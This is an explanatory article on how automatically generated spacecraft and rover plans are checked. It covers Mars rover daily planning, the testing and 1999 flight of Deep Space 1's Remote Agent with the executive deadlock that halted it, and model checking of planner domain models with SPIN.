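# Checking automatically generated plans before execution in spacecraft and robotic missions

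## How spacecraft plans are made and checked

A spacecraft plan is a set of activities, such as a drive, a photograph or a period of heating, with the times when the vehicle may carry them out and the constraints between them. Software now does much of the planning. On some missions it only picks start times and adds the heating that cold motors need. On others it also chooses the activities, sometimes on board and without anyone on Earth reviewing the plan first. *Command Errors*, a set of working notes on spacecraft operations, describes consequences of mistakes ranging from a missed observation to the permanent loss of the spacecraft. Missions therefore check a plan before the vehicle acts on it.

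### Why the plan comes first

Operators on Earth cannot drive a Mars rover in real time. A radio signal takes 6 to 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, according to *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009), which describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran the twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity. A driver who saw a rock in front of the wheels could be looking at a picture 22 minutes old, and a command to stop would take another 22 minutes to arrive.

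Rovers also have few contacts with Earth. Earth is below a rover's horizon for about 12 hours a day, and the direct link is slow even when Earth is up, so rovers relay their data through orbiters that pass overhead. Spirit and Opportunity had four such passes per sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 40 minutes), each about fifteen minutes long. The team rarely used the two passes that fell in the Martian night, when the radio drew heavily on the batteries.

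A team can also lose the relay passes it has. In December 2025, NASA lost contact with MAVEN, one of the four orbiters then relaying for its rovers. It arranged extra passes from the other three while the rover teams adjusted their daily planning (NASA, 2025). The agency confirmed the following June that MAVEN was lost (Bartels, *Mars orbiter MAVEN is lost, NASA confirms*, 2026). On October 30, 2026, the main relay radio on the Perseverance rover stopped responding, and engineers found the backup transmitting at about half its proper power. Jspace News reported in November that the rover was limited to its direct link to Earth and that science was paused to leave room for diagnostic data (*Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults*, 2026).

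Power is also scarce. Spirit and Opportunity ran on sunlight, and dust in the air made each day's supply uncertain. Curiosity and Perseverance carry plutonium generators, which are steadier but weaken as the plutonium decays. Curiosity's batteries now take longer to recharge and less energy is left for science, so its team keeps a daily power budget covering every device that draws on the batteries, as JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025) explains. Planners must divide that budget among the heaters, radio, computer and instruments before the day starts.

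Orbiters are easier to plan for than rovers. Navigators fix an orbiter's path long in advance, so scientists can schedule observations months ahead. Lakdawalla explains in *Mars Operations* that a rover team, by contrast, cannot plan the next day until it receives data on the vehicle's condition and the landscape around it.

### One sol, from request to telemetry

The team operating Perseverance, the rover that landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021, keeps a rough plan for the next three to five sols (Martian days), listing the radio passes and the highest-priority activities. Each planning day, the team works out the details of the next sol or two. Deliz, Connell and colleagues, in *COCPIT*, describe the web-based program used for most of this work. Engineers and scientists in North America and Europe use it to edit the same plan at once.

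The day begins with a kickoff meeting. From then on, a note-taker called the tactical documentarian records each decision so that, according to NASA, the next day's team knows what happened and why. Scientists pick targets in the newest images and request observations, within limits set by energy, time and data volume. The Spirit and Opportunity team learned to settle these limits early, using a rough spreadsheet that took less than 15 minutes per sol to fill in. Before that change, planning a single sol's activities had taken up to four hours. Afterwards, the team often planned as many as three sols in under 45 minutes.

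The requests then become an activity plan. COCPIT uses each activity's settings, such as a camera's filter and number of frames, to calculate its duration, energy use and data volume. A companion program, Copilot, works out the start times and adds heating and the periods when the computer must be awake. If a person has fixed a start time that breaks one of the restrictions, Copilot leaves that activity unscheduled.

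A rover cannot run an activity plan directly, so the team turns it into command sequences, which are lists of low-level commands. A master sequence wakes the computer and shuts it down at set times, and it starts the submasters, which start the sequences for single activities. Engineers do more of the work by hand for drives and arm movements. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can tell what lies under the surface dust. A rover may slide sideways or dig a wheel into a hole, so engineers break a drive into short steps with a progress or safety check after each. For Spirit and Opportunity, the team finished by simulating all the sequences together in a batch to catch timing errors and broken rules. The team had about ten hours for the whole process.

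Uplink, the sending of commands to the vehicle, normally happens once a sol, in the Martian morning. Space Daily's *A Sol in the Life of a Rover* describes Perseverance's sol 345. The sun rose at 05:16, and the rover did housekeeping until the new plan arrived at around 11:00. At 11:37 it photographed the sun to measure the haze. The helicopter Ingenuity took off at 11:50 for its 19th flight.

The rover sends back telemetry, which consists of images, measurements and reports on its state. For each sol, the team marks one relay pass as "decisional", meaning that its data should reach Earth before the next planning shift starts. Pictures taken at the end of a drive usually have to fit into that pass, because the team cannot choose new targets or a new route without them. In the planning software, the actual battery charge and amount of stored data from telemetry replace the predicted figures,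 and the next plan starts from these actual values.

### The parts of a planning system

To add the right amount of heating, Copilot needs a domain model, a description of the vehicle that lists what each activity requires, changes and consumes. On Perseverance, most of this model is in an "Activity Dictionary", which holds the settings, formulas, power use, data volume, heating needs and required hardware state for every type of activity.

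A planner is software that uses the domain model to choose activities or their times. A planner that only sets the times of given activities, as Copilot does, is a scheduler. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* separates the general-purpose reasoning engine in such software from the model of a particular spacecraft. The engine changes little between spacecraft, but engineers write a new model for each one.

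The executive is the onboard software that starts, monitors and stops the activities of a plan. It matters most when the plan leaves some details undecided, such as the exact start time of an activity within a permitted range.

Flight rules are written operating restrictions that every plan must obey unless the mission grants a waiver. An invented example is *do not turn the camera mast while its motor is colder than −50 °C*. Many real rules have the same form, which *Command Errors* gives as "Don't execute command X in condition Y". A program can easily search the sequences for the command, but checking the condition is harder. For example, the motor's temperature at 10:40 tomorrow has to be predicted with a thermal model, which may be inaccurate. *Command Errors* recommends that a check have a third possible result besides pass and fail, for cases where the command is present but the program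 can't evaluate the condition. On the Mars rovers, software screens for violations and people judge what it finds.

Barrett and colleagues defend waivers of flight rules because a rule may not apply in the circumstances, or the vehicle may already be in trouble and breaking the rule may be safer. They complain that planning researchers tend to treat flight rules as absolute constraints, and say that a tool that allows no exceptions is much less useful in real operations.

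### Where the error can sit

If a plan turns the mast while its motor is cold, the fault could be in any of several places, and a check that finds faults in one place will usually miss them in the others.

The error may be in the plan. For example, someone may have shortened the heating to fit in another photograph, and the team can find the error by comparing the plan with the flight rules. This is a plan check in the strict sense because it covers only one plan, and the team must repeat it for the next.

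The domain model can also be wrong. For example, an engineer might type 2 minutes of heating instead of 20. Every plan would then contain too little heating but still agree with the model. Engineers therefore have to compare the model with what they intended, usually by writing down properties that should always hold, such as "the mast never turns before its motor is warm", and looking for a counterexample. Model checking automates this search by exploring every reachable state of the model for violations.

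The planner's own code may also have a bug that makes it drop the heating constraint even though the model states it correctly. Pecheur suggests that the engine's designers should do the hard verification once, so that people who write domain models can trust the engine as a C programmer trusts the compiler. That division of labour seems right, but testing is still needed. A sound engine with a sensible model can still fail to find a plan that exists, because planning problems are so hard that engines rely on shortcuts. Thorough testing produces far more plans than people can read, so testers use a test oracle, a program that decides whether a test's output is correct.

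Finally, the plan, the model and the code may all be consistent with one another and still predict the wrong behaviour. To check for this, engineers run the command sequences where a mistake would do little harm. *Command Errors* lists the options, from software models of the spacecraft's behaviour and resources, through the real flight software on a ground computer, to a copy of the flight hardware. The person who wrote the sequences then compares the result with what they wanted. A simulator may show that the motor is still at −58 °C after 20 minutes of heating, but only if its thermal model is better than the planner's. If it uses the planner's figures, it will repeat the planner's mistake.

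### Testing whether the times fit

Planners can check by hand whether a few activities fit in the time available. Suppose a rover must heat its camera for at least 20 minutes after waking up, then spend 45 minutes imaging and finish before a radio pass that begins 60 minutes after wake-up. Heating and imaging take at least 65 minutes, so no schedule works. Such conflicts aren't obvious among a hundred activities, so planners need a method that works for plans of any size.

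The usual tool is a simple temporal network, a graph of events joined by minimum and maximum delays. In this example, W, S, E and P are the times, in minutes, of wake-up (when heating starts), the start of imaging, the end of imaging and the start of the pass. Every requirement can then be written as an upper limit on one time minus another, and drawn as an arrow whose length is that limit.

| Requirement | Inequality | Arrow | Length |
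|---|---|---|---|
| The pass begins 60 minutes after wake-up | P − W ≤ 60 | W to P | 60 |
| Imaging ends before the pass begins | E − P ≤ 0 | P to E | 0 |
| Imaging takes 45 minutes | S − E ≤ −45 | E to S | −45 |
| Heating takes at least 20 minutes | W − S ≤ −20 | S to W | −20 |

A minimum delay gives an arrow pointing backwards in time with a negative length. (The pass time and the imaging time are exact, so each also gives an arrow in the opposite direction, W − P ≤ −60 and E − S ≤ 45, but those two play no part in the conflict.)

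The four arrows form a loop from W back to W with length 60 + 0 − 45 − 20 = −5. Adding the four inequalities gives 0 ≤ −5, because each event appears on the left once with a plus and once with a minus. No choice of times can make that true, so no schedule exists. Conversely, if no loop in the network has a negative length, a schedule exists.

A shortest-path calculation finds such loops without listing them. It starts with W at distance 0 and everything else unreached, then goes over all the arrows in rounds, lowering a distance whenever an arrow gives a shorter path.

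- Round 1 puts P at 60.
- Round 2 puts E at 60.
- Round 3 puts S at 15.
- Round 4 puts W at −5.

Each distance is the latest time at which its event can happen. Imaging must start by minute 15 to finish before the pass, so heating must begin by minute −5, five minutes before the rover wakes up. In a network of four events, the distances stop changing within three rounds unless there is a negative loop, so any change in the fourth round proves that the plan is impossible.

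If the pass moves to minute 70, the loop adds up to +5. The distances, which give the latest times, are then 0 for W, 25 for S, 70 for E and 70 for P. The same calculation along the arrows leading back to W gives the earliest times, and the earliest for S is minute 20. Imaging can start at any time from minute 20 to minute 25, so the plan has only five minutes of slack.

COCPIT contains a temporal constraint network of this general kind and displays warnings while people are still editing. In an example from Deliz and colleagues, someone lengthens a drive until the pictures due after it no longer fit before the decisional pass. Energy and data volume need separate calculations. The network test also assumes that the team can choose every delay within its permitted range, but the team can't choose how long a drive takes when that depends on the sand.

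### The figure of 20 minutes

With the radio pass at minute 70, the plan is consistent. But suppose the night was colder than the thermal model predicted and the motor needs 30 minutes to warm up. Then either the mast turns while the motor is too cold, which breaks the flight rule, or imaging starts late and runs until minute 75, five minutes into the pass. The check would miss this problem because its arithmetic, though correct, used the wrong warm-up time.

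Pecheur makes the same point about model checking: any result depends on the unstated assumption that the model reflects the real design. Teams add margin, which is extra time or energy in case a prediction is off. Engineers have traditionally written command files for the worst case, which is safe but wasteful, since most activities finish in close to their best time. JPL has reduced some of this waste on Curiosity by letting the rover go to sleep early when it finishes ahead of schedule. But the size of a margin is a guess about how wrong the model could be. Judging a plan that passed its checks therefore requires knowing which model the checks used and how closely it matched the hardware and the terrain on the day.

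## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, 1999

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. One was Remote Agent, a program that planned the probe's activities on board and carried them out during one week of May 1999. Nobody on Earth reviewed a plan before the probe acted on it. Rover teams check each day's plan, but the checks on Remote Agent had to be done beforehand and give confidence in every plan the software might produce.

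Engineers at JPL and at NASA's Ames Research Center built Remote Agent between 1995 and 1999 for about $8 million. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes the system's three main parts: a planner, an executive and a fault-diagnosis program called Livingstone.

### From goals to timelines

Remote Agent took goals instead of command sequences, and its planner worked out how to meet them. For the experiment, its only goals were to spend an hour a day finding the probe's position and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

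It did so on a set of parallel timelines, one for each thing that changes over time, such as the direction in which the probe points, the state of the engine or the state of the camera. A token is a stretch of one timeline with a start, an end and a value. A turn is a token, and so is a period of pointing steadily at Earth, so the planner could treat activities and conditions alike. For each kind of token, the domain model listed what had to surround it. A thrusting token, for example, needed:

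- a period of engine standby immediately before it and another immediately after it
- a period of steady pointing that lasted at least as long as the thrusting
- 2,416 watts of power.

Each period of steady pointing required the probe to turn to the new direction beforehand and away from it afterward. The planner got the length of each turn from the attitude-control software and the choice of asteroids to photograph from the navigation software. It began with a plan that held only the goals and the probe's current state. Then it added the tokens the rules required, and the tokens that those tokens required, until nothing was missing. When it reached a conflict, it undid its latest choice and tried another. The finished plans had 15 to 25 activities and 50 to 80 tokens, and each took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on the probe's slow processor.

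The executive received the plan and broke each activity into commands for the flight software. It also monitored the conditions each activity needed. If the camera had to stay on for a series of pictures but switched off, the executive tried to turn it on again.

Livingstone reported the state of the hardware to the executive. It modeled each component as a short list of modes, such as on, off, stuck on and stuck off for a switch. It received every command the executive sent, predicted roughly what the sensors should show, and compared this with the readings. If current still flowed after a command to switch off the camera, Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of modes that would explain the readings, then used the same model to find a repair, such as repeating the command. When no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the probe in a safe standby state and requested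 a new plan that took the broken part into account.

### Choosing a few hundred tests from billions

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes two ways the planner could fail. It could produce an incorrect plan, or it could produce no plan in the time allowed. No planner can avoid the second failure on every input, so the testers aimed to show that the planner would succeed on the likely inputs and on most of the others.

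Proving that the domain model could never lead to a bad plan would have been better. Smith and colleagues judged that this might work for some requirements but was almost certainly impossible as a general method, so they relied on tests. (Later researchers did apply model checking to planners' domain models.)

The testers described the planner's input with 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the state of the camera switch, the number of asteroids to photograph and the length of a turn. Many of these can take a huge number of values, so the testers picked a few for each, usually where they expected the planner's behaviour to change. Trying every combination of these few values would still have taken about 30 billion tests.

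The testers cut this down by requiring only that every *pair* of values occur together in at least one test. Take three invented parameters with two values each: the camera is ready or off, the probe points at Earth or at an asteroid, and thrust is low or high. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Camera | Pointing | Thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ready | Earth | low |
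| 2 | ready | asteroid | high |
| 3 | off | Earth | high |
| 4 | off | asteroid | low |

The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters, and a few hundred tests can cover a system with eighty of them. However, the tests miss some combinations of three values. In the table, for example, no test has the camera ready, the probe pointing at Earth and thrust high.

A test from such a set differs from a normal situation in many ways at once, so it is hard to see why it failed. The testers therefore made a second set in which each test changed just one value of a scenario that was known to work. If one of those tests failed, the cause was obvious. The pairs set had 126 tests and the single-change set had 119, and another 22 exercised the planner's connections to other software. (These add up to 267, although Smith and colleagues give a total of 289 and Bernard and colleagues count 269.)

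All the tests were variations on the goals the team expected to use in flight, so they gave good reason to trust the planner on similar goals but very little reason to trust it on others.

### The testbeds

The team ran most tests on cheap, fast machines and kept the realistic ones for a few. Bernard and colleagues list these machines and the tests run on them:

| Testbed | What it consisted of | Speed compared with real time | Tests |
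|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX | Workstations with the team's own simulators | 35 times | 269 planner tests, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed and Radbed | An ordinary or a flight-type processor with the team's own simulators | Up to 7 times | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | A flight-type processor with the mission's simulators | Same | 10, once |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware with the mission's simulators | Same | 10, repeated for two releases |
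| DS1 Testbed | Spare flight hardware with the mission's simulators | Same | 2, on the final release |

The argument for trusting the cheap machines was that Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software on all of them, and only the realism of the replies improved from one machine to the next. This is reasonable for the planner, which ran as one long calculation, but much weaker for the executive, whose behaviour depended on exactly when messages arrived.

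The mission also had a safeguard that did not depend on these tests. A single command, sent from Earth or by the probe's own fault protection, would shut Remote Agent down. Its testers therefore worried mainly that the program would endanger the probe by using too much memory or processor time, or by sending a harmful command. They ran a script that deliberately hogged the computer, checked the commands against the flight rules automatically, and had engineers for each part of the spacecraft review the commands from the normal scenarios. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues write in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that Remote Agent, as an experiment, did not have to meet the testing standards for ordinary flight software.

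### Test oracles made from the planner's own rules

The testers used two test oracles to check the hundreds of plans that each release of the software produced. One simply recorded whether the planner had delivered a plan in time. Deciding whether the plan was right took a more elaborate program, which Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, describe. They generated most of it automatically from the constraints in the domain model:

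1. They started from the planner's constraints on timing, of which there were more than 200. Each has the same basic form: for every token of one kind, there is a token of another kind that stands in a certain time relation to it.
2. A translator program turned each constraint into a database query.
3. For each test, the oracle loaded the finished plan into the database.
4. It ran all the queries and reported the results, which took about two minutes for a typical plan.

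One rule for the engine schedule required every idle period to begin exactly when a thrusting period ended and to end exactly when another began. The translator split this rule into two queries. For each idle period, the first searched for a thrusting period that ended when the idle period began, and the second searched for one that began when the idle period ended. Suppose a plan has the engine thrust from minute 0 to minute 600, sit idle until minute 660 and thrust again from minute 665. The first query succeeds, but the second finds no thrusting period that starts at minute 660, so the oracle reports a violation and points to the idle period.

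The planner's designers wanted more than a pass or fail result, so Feather and Smith made the oracle report the reasons for its result. For each rule a plan satisfied, the oracle listed the tokens that satisfied it. It separately noted rules that a plan satisfied trivially, such as a rule about thrusting in a plan with no thrusting, because such a plan had not tested the rule. When a rule extended past the end of the period the plan covered, the oracle recorded what the next plan still had to satisfy.

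Because the queries were generated automatically, nobody had to rewrite 200 of them by hand each time the domain model changed. The queries also checked the finished plan without using the planner's search code, so if a bug in that code made the planner ignore a constraint, the oracle would detect the resulting violation.

The check would not detect an error in the domain model. If an engineer had left out the model's rule against taking pictures while the engine was thrusting, the planner could have scheduled pictures during thrusting. The translator would have produced no query about it, and the plan would have passed. The check would also have missed a rule with the wrong number in it. For this reason, Smith and colleagues saw little point in checking the model against itself.

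The team therefore needed a second description of a good plan. They wrote a small set of requirements in formal logic, with English versions that spacecraft engineers could check without learning the planner's language, and the oracle tested plans against these too. For some especially complicated rules, Feather and Smith wrote the queries by hand from a plain-language statement of the rule instead of from the model. This made the same mistake much less likely to appear in both the model and the checks, but the engineers could still have forgotten a requirement, or the English could have differed from the logic.

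### What the tests found and what they missed

Between April 1997 and April 1999, the developers and testers filed 580 problem reports, of which 233 concerned the planner, 100 the executive and 85 Livingstone. The total number of faults was probably higher. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues mention more than 800 bugs fixed in six months and say that developers often fixed bugs without filing a report.

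Smith and colleagues sorted 193 of the planner's faults by the tests that exposed them. The single-change tests found 104, and the pairs tests found another 25. The remaining 64 were found by tests of the connections to other software or by chance during development. Together, the single-change and pairs tests found 88 percent of the faults that led to a bad plan or no plan, but only about half of those in the planner's engine and interfaces. These percentages don't account for any faults that went undetected.

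More problems appeared early in 1999, after the formal tests of the planner had finished. In most of them the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in time. There were several reasons for this:

- The testers had assumed that a turn would take at most 20 minutes, but some turns took more than an hour.
- The mission's managers changed the experiment. The team had prepared a 12-hour scenario, to build confidence, and a six-day one. In March 1999 the managers ruled out switching the camera off, because of concerns about its temperature, and they limited thrusting to 12 hours so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid. The team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one. It left hardly any spare time between activities, so the planner had to undo its choices far more often.
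- One failure occurred only for certain combinations of three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next session of asteroid photography, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. Tests that cover every pair of values can miss such a combination.

The assumption about turns was an error in modeling the probe, like the invented heating time in the previous section, but this error was in the tests. More tests between 0 and 20 minutes would not have revealed it.

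The team had no time to redo the whole test campaign, so they focused on the event that worried them most, replanning after a fault. The planner might have to do this at any second of the two days, which gave 172,800 possible start times. Using their knowledge of the domain model, the engineers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and they ran 88 tests at, near and between those moments. They found two new bugs. They also calculated that the planner would still fail for about 0.5 percent of start times, or about 14 minutes in total, and prepared procedures for that case.

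By then the team no longer fixed every bug. From January 1999, a board of senior members considered each proposed change. It turned down 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. Changing software that had already passed its tests would have required new tests, which were slow. The board often preferred to leave a known bug alone and choose a scenario that would not trigger it.

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they had no measure of how much of the domain model a set of tests covered, so they couldn't tell how reliable the planner was. They chose test values by intuition and missed the three-way combination as a result. They had not tested other sets of goals. They estimated that 175 tests could cover every pair of values for any set with up to three goals of each kind, but they didn't know whether covering pairs would be enough.

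People's time was the main limit on testing. A typical round of tests took 5.6 working weeks, but running the tests and the oracles took only 0.1 weeks. About three weeks went to updating the tests and tools whenever the planner's inputs changed, and to finding the resulting mistakes. Much of the rest went to working out why tests had failed, because the oracles could not explain the failures.

### The flight

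The team had three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May 1999. On 6 May an unrelated fault put the probe into its protective safe mode. The recovery took about a week, and the managers then took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid encounter. With one week left, the team skipped the 12-hour scenario, in which the probe would have run a plan made on Earth. The first plan Remote Agent carried out in space was therefore one it had made on board.

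Telemetry confirmed at 11:04 am Pacific time on Monday 17 May that the experiment had started. The engineers soon saw that the onboard planner was unexpectedly undoing many more of its choices than the ground copy had in a testbed rehearsal the day before. It still found a correct plan. The engineers later discovered that the file listing the asteroids was different on the probe, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem from the one they had rehearsed. Bernard and colleagues count this in the planner's favour, since it had coped with a late change to its goals. The episode also shows that a rehearsal can easily differ from the flight even when the software is identical.

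The scenario then went as intended. The team simulated a stuck camera switch, and Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on. The probe turned towards its asteroids, photographed them and started its engine.

At around 7 am on Tuesday 18 May, the engineers realised that the engine should have stopped and had not. The plan correctly included the end of the thrusting, but the executive had stopped working through the plan and never sent the command. Even a thorough check of the plan would not have caught this fault. The telemetry contained a message for every significant event, so the team could quickly tell that Remote Agent was still running and had not abandoned the plan. They collected more information by sending the executive simple commands from the ground, and then ended the experiment. Remote Agent had by then met about 70 percent of its objectives.

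By late afternoon the team had found the cause, a timing fault in the executive, and written a correction. Overnight, in about ten hours, they designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. The mission's managers approved the scenario but refused the correction because it had not been tested enough. They considered the fault very unlikely to recur in six hours.

The new scenario ran on Friday 21 May. As the engine started up, a message about its state was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, and Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The team had known that lost messages could cause this, but had decided that resending the readings at regular intervals, which would have prevented it, was outside the scope of the experiment. The mismatch was harmless, and the scenario continued to the end.

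Bernard and colleagues report that the two runs together met 100 percent of the objectives. Each objective was an ability that had to be demonstrated successfully only once, such as making plans on board, rejecting goals that could not be met or making a new plan after a failure. The runs could therefore meet every objective despite a halt on the second day, and the figure isn't an estimate of how often Remote Agent would have worked on a longer mission.

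### The deadlock in the executive

The executive had several threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on the processor. The processor can switch between them at almost any point. Two of the threads depended on each other, and each would sleep until the other sent it a signal.

A thread that is busy can miss a signal, so the programmers had added a counter that went up by one with every signal. Before going to sleep, a thread compared the counter with the value it had last seen. If the counter had gone up, there was new work to do and the thread stayed awake. Havelund and colleagues explain how this went wrong. Call the threads A and B, and suppose that the counter for A's signals stands at 7:

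1. A checks the counter, finds 7 as before and concludes that it can go to sleep.
2. Before A actually does so, the processor switches to B.
3. B sends its signal, and the counter goes up to 8. A is not asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
4. B finishes its work and goes to sleep until A sends a signal.
5. The processor switches back to A. It has already checked the counter, so it goes to sleep until B sends a signal.

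Each thread now waits indefinitely for the other, which is called a deadlock. The usual remedy is a critical section, which makes checking and going to sleep a single step that no other thread can interrupt, but the programmers had left it out.

The fault caused a failure only if the processor switched threads in the brief gap between steps 1 and 5 and B sent its signal during that gap. This never happened on the ground in thousands of chances, including those during more than 300 hours of whole-system tests. Testers don't control when a processor switches threads, and the timing depends on what else the computer is doing, so more of the same tests would probably have missed the fault too.

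### Model checking before and after the flight

Model checking explores the possible orders of events, whereas a test covers only the order that happens to occur. Havelund, Lowry and Penix applied it to Remote Agent's executive in April and May 1997, two years before the flight (*Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*, 2001).

The model covered the part of the executive that tracked the conditions running activities needed. It reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to 500 lines and included only a few activities and conditions, so that the SPIN model checker could explore every state. SPIN checked two properties: that an activity gives up all its claims on conditions before it ends, and that when a condition fails, every activity relying on it is stopped. The search took between half a second and 20 seconds, depending on the version of the model, and covered up to 200,000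 states. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks.

Using SPIN, the researchers found five errors in the code. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and one wasted time by running some code twice. The developers agreed that testing would probably not have found these errors. The researchers had used their judgement to simplify the code into a model, without proving that the model preserved every error, so they could have missed some. But all the errors they found in the model were also in the real code.

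One of the five errors was in a background task that compared the conditions activities needed with the actual state of the probe. The task checked a counter, then slept until something changed. SPIN found a sequence of events in which a condition failed after the check but before the task was asleep, so the task did not detect the failure. The same mistake halted the executive in flight, and the researchers had proposed the same remedy, a critical section.

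The mistake still reached the spacecraft because it was in a different part of the executive, which the programmers wrote after the 1997 analysis ended. The researchers wanted to learn whether model checking was useful for such software. It was not their job to check all of Remote Agent, and they did not have the staff to do so. Their method also required weeks of manual translation for every new piece of code.

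After Remote Agent halted in flight, researchers at NASA Ames tried to find out whether model checking could have caught the fault. They got the executive's code on Friday 21 May and gave themselves the weekend. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, without being told what the first suspected, wrote a simplified version in Java, which Java PathFinder translated for the model checker SPIN. By Sunday they had found a deadlock, which proved to be the one that had occurred in flight.

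This was easier than finding an unknown fault in the whole program, because the researchers knew that there was an error and that it involved signals between two processes. Members of both groups also recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped them decide where to look. The experience suggests that a programmer who knew of the 1997 error might have found the new one just by reading the code. SPIN added proof that the suspicious lines could deadlock.

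Bernard and colleagues concluded that their tests had been too narrow. They had designed the tests to exercise the domain models and assumed that the same tests would exercise the general-purpose engines enough. That was reasonable for old code that had already worked with many models, but not for the newer parts of the executive. Like Pecheur, they recommended verifying the engines thoroughly before building models on them, an expense that several missions can share.

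## Model checking the rules a planner works from

Even a thoroughly verified planning engine will produce bad plans if its domain model is wrong. In the preface to *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) report from experience that most errors are in domain models. They give no counts, and the fault that halted Remote Agent was in its executive. But the claim is plausible, because many projects use the same engine while a single team writes and tests each domain model.

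Testing finds such errors slowly. Engineers using Aspen, a JPL planner, typically generated about a hundred plans for various goals and read them for anything undesirable. With model checking, they instead describe an undesirable plan, and a program searches for one among all the plans the domain model allows.

### From planning rules to a search

A planner looks for a sequence of activities that reaches a goal. A model checker looks for a sequence of steps, taken by several processes running side by side, that violates a property. The two jobs are similar enough for engineers to translate a domain model into input for a model checker:

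- Each activity becomes a process with two steps, its beginning and its end. The process cannot begin until the activity's requirements hold.
- Each resource or condition, such as the battery charge or a camera's temperature, becomes a variable that all the processes share and change.
- A constraint on order becomes a wait. If charging must end before drilling ends, the drilling process cannot take its last step until the charging process has taken its own.
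- The property is that no unsafe plan exists.

If some order of steps breaks the property, the checker prints those steps as a counterexample, which is an unsafe plan that the rules would allow.

Take an invented rover with a spectrometer that must be warm before it runs. The rover has one power line, which every activity occupies while it runs, and each activity runs at most once. The instrument starts cold and the data store starts empty. The goal is to send one measurement, and an engineer writes these rules:

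| Activity | Can begin when | Effect when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | the power line is free | the instrument is warm |
| Measure | the power line is free and the store is empty | the store is full |
| Send | the power line is free and the store is full | the store is empty |

The engineer has left out the rule that Measure needs a warm instrument. Tests may never expose the omission, because if the planner's search happens to try Heat first, every test plan will heat the instrument and look correct.

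The engineer gives the model checker the property "no plan that sends a measurement begins Measure while the instrument is cold". At the start, either Heat or Measure can begin, and the checker follows both branches. Beginning with Heat leads only to the plan Heat, Measure, Send, which is safe. Beginning with Measure leads to the plans Measure, Send and Measure, Heat, Send, which both begin Measure while the instrument is cold. The checker reports whichever of these two it reaches first.

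The model has 13 reachable states, each defined by which activities have finished and which one is running. Once the engineer adds the missing requirement, seven states remain, and Heat, Measure, Send is the only sequence that reaches the goal. The checker can visit all seven states, so finding no errors proves that this model has none of the errors it checks for.

Model checking the rules does not prove that the rover will behave as they describe, because its instrument may cool in ways the rules omit. *SafeInferCom* (2026) describes a method for checking robots' plans against formal rules, and the method's guarantee excludes such omissions as well as failures in physical execution.

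### Planner models in Spin

In an early attempt, researchers at NASA Ames checked a small model of an autonomous robot written for Remote Agent's planner. According to Pecheur, they translated it by hand for three model checkers, SMV, SPIN and Murphi, and found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and Murphi each took about 30 seconds.

In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (2005), Smith, Holzmann and colleagues at JPL wrote a planner's rules in Promela, the input language of the SPIN model checker. Their model had activities that produce data, two activities that consume it, and a buffer with room for four blocks. They checked whether every plan includes five data-producing activities, because a plan with fewer would waste resources and miss the mission's science goals. SPIN found a counterexample in which both consuming activities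 ran at the start, when the buffer was empty. Four producing activities then filled the buffer, and no consuming activity was left to make room for the fifth.

Translating a mission's rules by hand is slow, and the rules keep changing, so Havelund, Groce and colleagues built Map, a tool that automatically translates Aspen's domain models into Promela (*Automated Testing of Planning Models*). Map leaves out details that cannot affect planning, such as the name of the hole a rover is to drill.

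They demonstrated Map on a small model of a rover that drills, recharges, and transmits its results to a spacecraft that relays them to Earth. To get a plan out of SPIN, they asked it to prove that no transmission could ever happen, so that any counterexample would be a plan that ends in a transmission. Their checks went as follows:

1. SPIN returned a plan that transmitted before it drilled. The transmission activity had no rule requiring data in the buffer, so they added one.
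2. SPIN then found no plan at all. The battery started at 75 units and could gain 25 by charging, while drilling used 70 and transmitting used 30. That left nothing, and the rules required a reserve of 10. They raised the starting charge to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110, and SPIN returned a plan that drilled, charged and transmitted.
3. They asked for a plan that transmitted without drilling first, and SPIN reported that none existed.

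A domain model that allows no plans satisfies every safety property, so engineers also need to check that it allows the plans they want.

The larger trial used the domain model for Earth Observing-1, a satellite that Aspen commanded. The model had about 7,300 lines and well over 100 activities, and Map turned it into about 4,000 lines of Promela. The satellite's two imaging instruments shared a data recorder, and the designers feared that one activity might read from it while another was writing. SPIN found no plan in which this happened. It explored 10 million states in one search and 2.5 billion in another. The larger search took 2.6 days on one processor and eight hours on eight processors.

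Neither search was complete. SPIN saved memory with bit-state hashing, which marks a few bits in a table for each visited state instead of storing the state itself. Two different states can share the same bits, in which case SPIN treats the second as already visited and skips it. Any error it reports is a real error in the model, but it can miss errors that lie beyond a skipped state. Havelund and colleagues describe the result as showing with high probability that there are no unsafe plans. However, they give neither the probability nor the share of the state space that SPIN explored, and they checked only one property. The result is better read as a very large test, covering far more cases than a hundred plans read by hand.

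### The number of states

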